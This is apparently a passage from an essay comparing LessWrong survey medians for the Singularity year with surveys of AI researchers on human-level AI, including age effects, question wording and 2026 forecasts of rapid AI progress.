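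Comparing people of different ages is a better test. If the law holds, a 60-year-old should expect a much shorter wait than a 25-year-old. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* covers 65 public predictions of human-level AI, originally collected for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The correlation between age and predicted wait is −0.017, practically zero. With so few predictions, though, the true correlation could still be about −0.25.

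The LessWrong surveys also asked for age. In 2013 Yvain published a long list of significant correlations between numerical answers, which did not include one between age and Singularity year. But if the enormous answers were still in the data, they would have hidden any relationship.

Even if the law is true, it can't explain why the median answer fell from 2080 to 2040 between the 2011 and 2023 surveys. Respondents' median age rose from 25 to 29 over that period. If everyone had predicted a Singularity for the year they turned 80, the median answer would have risen from about 2066 to about 2074.

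### Surveys of AI researchers

Researchers' forecasts help show whether opinion also changed outside LessWrong. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), last updated in 2024, lists 20 surveys about human-level AI. The table compares five of them with LessWrong surveys from the same years. For the researchers, it gives the year by which they thought there was a 50% chance of human-level AI.

| Year | LessWrong: Singularity | Researchers: human-level AI | Researchers surveyed |
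|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 2067 | 2040 | 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence |
| 2011 | 2080 | 2050 | 35 people at a conference on its impacts |
| 2016 | 2080 | 2061 | 352 machine learning researchers |
| 2022 | 2043 | 2060 | authors at two machine learning conferences |
| 2023 | 2040 | 2047 | authors at six AI venues |

Up to 2016, the LessWrong median was 19 to 30 years later than the researchers' year. From 2022 it was earlier, first by 17 years and then by 7.

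However, human-level AI and the Singularity are different events. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 survey, which asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey also asked how likely AI was to be vastly better than humans at all tasks within two years of that point, and the median answer was only 10%. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the median respondent gave a 60% chance of vastly better AI within 30 years of human-level AI. A researcher who expected human-level AI in 2061 might therefore have dated the Singularity to 2080 or later, much as LessWrong respondents did in 2016. The 2022 difference is more striking, because LessWrong respondents dated the Singularity earlier than researchers dated human-level AI, which would normally come first.

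AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* describes a poll that asked about something closer to the Singularity. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni asked fellows of an AI association when "superintelligence" would arrive, and 67% expected it in more than 25 years, or after 2041. In the LessWrong survey of the same year, at least three quarters of those who gave a year put the Singularity after 2042. The two groups seem to have had fairly similar expectations, although the LessWrong figure leaves out people who gave no year.

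Researchers' forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues asked some people for the year by which AI would have a given probability of arriving, and others for the probability that it would arrive within a given number of years. The second version produced later forecasts. In 2022, people given the first version forecast human-level AI in 29 years, while those given the second forecast it in 46. LessWrong respondents also give a year, so the fairer comparison for 2022 is with the first version's 2051, which is eight years later than LessWrong's 2043, rather than 17.

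An even larger difference appeared when the 2016 survey asked about occupations instead of tasks. Researchers gave a 50% chance of machines being able to do every task within 45 years, but put the full automation of all occupations 122 years away. Part of the move from 2050 to 2061 may also come from a stricter definition. The 2011 survey asked only about "human-level machine intelligence", while the 2016 survey required machines to beat human workers at every task.

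AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys are easier to compare because most of the questions were the same. In the fourteen months between them, forecasts of human-level performance moved one to five decades earlier, after the main forecast had moved by only about a year from 2016 to 2022. AI Impacts invited people who had published at AI conferences, so changes in LessWrong's readership can't explain this shift. The researchers' shift makes a real change of opinion on LessWrong more plausible, though the LessWrong median had already fallen to 2043 in 2022, when the researchers' forecast was still 2060.

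### The old medians and forecasts from 2026

Some forecasters now expect the decisive steps much sooner than even the recent LessWrong medians. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows AI development much. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

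Their main evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI caused most of the speedup. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had implied less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November 2026.

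If the Singularity begins when AI takes over AI research, their forecast puts it 53 years before the 2011 median and 13 years before the 2024 median. At least three quarters of the 2024 respondents who gave a year chose 2032 or later, so their answers would also be too late if the forecast is right.

Many other forecasters have also been too cautious recently. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

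In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%.

These errors make the old Singularity medians look too late, but AI can solve a hard mathematical problem without transforming the world. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Someone who thinks of the Singularity as an economic upheaval has less reason to choose an earlier date than someone who thinks of it as AI improving itself.

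### What would show that the early answers were wrong

The median answer in 2011 was 2080. Respondents who gave that year were saying that the Singularity had an even chance of happening before then, so a Singularity in 2028 would not by itself prove them wrong. How well they had forecast it would depend on how much probability they gave to early dates, which the survey did not record.

Suppose one respondent thought the Singularity equally likely to arrive in any year, given that it hadn't arrived already. An even chance by 2080 then implies about 1% a year, or roughly 16% by 2028, so an arrival in 2028 would surprise this person no more than rolling a six. Another respondent might have been almost certain that it would come between 2070 and 2090, and would be badly wrong if it came in 2028.

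The group as a whole would look worse if the Singularity came in 2028. At least three quarters of the 2011 answers were 2050 or later, so it would have come at least 22 years before the date when most respondents thought it became as likely as not. The hundreds of late answers would not be independent mistakes, though, because the respondents read the same website and many of the same arguments.

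If the Singularity comes late, the recent answers will be further off than the old ones. For example, if it arrives in 2100, an answer of 2040 given in 2024 will have been 60 years too early, and an answer of 2080 given in 2011 will have been 20 years too early. If it never arrives, nobody can score the conditional answers, because they apply only if there is a Singularity.
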